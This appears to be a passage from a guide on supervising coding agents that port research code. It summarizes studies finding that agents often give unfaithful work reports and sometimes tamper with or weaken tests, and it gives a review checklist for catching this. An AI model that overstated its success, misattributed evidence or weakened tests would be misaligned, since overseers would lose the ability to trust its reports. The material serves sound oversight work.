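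There is less evidence that agents routinely tamper with existing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories and found that, for changes of the same size, those made with agents were more likely to add tests and less likely to modify or delete existing ones. But reviewers may have rejected the worst attempts before merging. *Low-Cost Assays* also found that agents rarely took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 configurations never did so in 12 runs, and two did so twice.

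New tests can still be weak. Luu finds in *agentic testing* that agents test badly by default, and that when asked for a particular technique, they often write their usual tests in a different framework. The instructions should therefore describe both the kind of test and the error it has to catch.

### False reports of completed work

Agents make false or unsupported claims much more often than they deliberately cheat. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one such claim in 162 of them (37%). The sessions came from public repositories whose developers agreed to share their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

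The agent had often done real work. In one case, it merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong branch. In another, it reported that a fix was running in production, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous version.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The table applies their categories to a port, with invented examples:

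| Type of claim | Share of cases | Example in a port | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | "Steering works", tested only on the prompt | Which conditions did the agent test? |
| Misreported observation | 13% | "All layers match", although the script only printed the differences | What does the log show? |
| Faulty explanation | 12% | "The new model has no deception direction" | What rules out a broken probe? |
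| Misattributed evidence | 8% | A parity result from before the last edit | Which version of the code produced it? |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.)

Tests that the agent wrote itself are weak evidence that its code works, even when they pass. In *FeatureArc*, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests. That is barely higher than the 50.4% hidden-test pass rate across all stages.

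### Checking each stage before the next

An undetected mistake does more harm when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten agents on series of 20 consecutive programming requests. The agents completed 95% of requests on average when they worked from correct code, but only 51% of the full series. A request was about twice as likely to fail if it came after an undetected mistake. Part of that difference was because those requests were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the developers' code.

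Once the agents' code had passed hidden tests, it was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. A researcher should therefore approve the port in stages, for example by checking the tokens and activations before the agent fits a probe.

The feedback can be brief. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired 28–60% of newly failing tests at the next step, up from 8–30%, depending on the model. In experiments with two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as saying three times that verification had failed. Specific feedback, such as "The hook reads position 30, but the question ends at 29", is therefore more useful than "still wrong".

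A second agent can help with some of this checking, but it shouldn't make the final decision on whether the code is correct. In the BOBA study, models that reviewed finished code were right only 53% of the time. Some accepted most of the incorrect code, and others rejected about half of the correct code.

Comparing a report with the agent's log seems easier. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, GPT-6 Astra found 60% of those that Yang and colleagues had identified. With their more detailed procedure, it found 87%, and 91% of its warnings were correct. Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, and they warn that their annotations may contain the same errors the detector makes. A researcher could run such a check on every report and look up the evidence for each warning herself.

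### Review as the bottleneck

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

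The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. That is somewhat reassuring for ordinary software but less so for a port, because developers won't reverse a change if they haven't noticed the error in it.

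In the same study, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. At about 44 pull requests per developer, $856 comes to roughly $19 per pull request. These figures leave out developers' and reviewers' time, so they don't show whether an agent is cheaper than a person.

Reviewers can use AI to decide what to focus on. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to prioritize changes. Reviewing a port in a fixed order makes it less likely that someone spends an hour on code style and misses a wrong token position.

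The reviewer should check changes to tests first, because a weakened test makes every later result less reliable. She looks for edited reference files, looser tolerances, skipped tests, mocks and deleted assertions. If she finds any, she should get an explanation before she continues.

The reviewer next checks token positions by reading the printed tokens for a few prompts. This takes minutes, and one wrong position can invalidate a probe, a steering experiment or a loss mask. The reviewer then compares the list of trainable parameters with the counts expected from the configuration file to check that the adapters are on the intended experts and layers.

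Hook points take longer to check because the researcher has to compare each one with the reference implementation's forward pass. She can start with the hook points that the main result depends on and ask the agent to make an edit with a predictable effect at each one. She can check the remaining code after these checks pass.

If the reviewer finds an error, she should rerun all the earlier tests after the agent fixes it. In the BOBA study, repair rounds increased by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of series in which the agent broke a working test.
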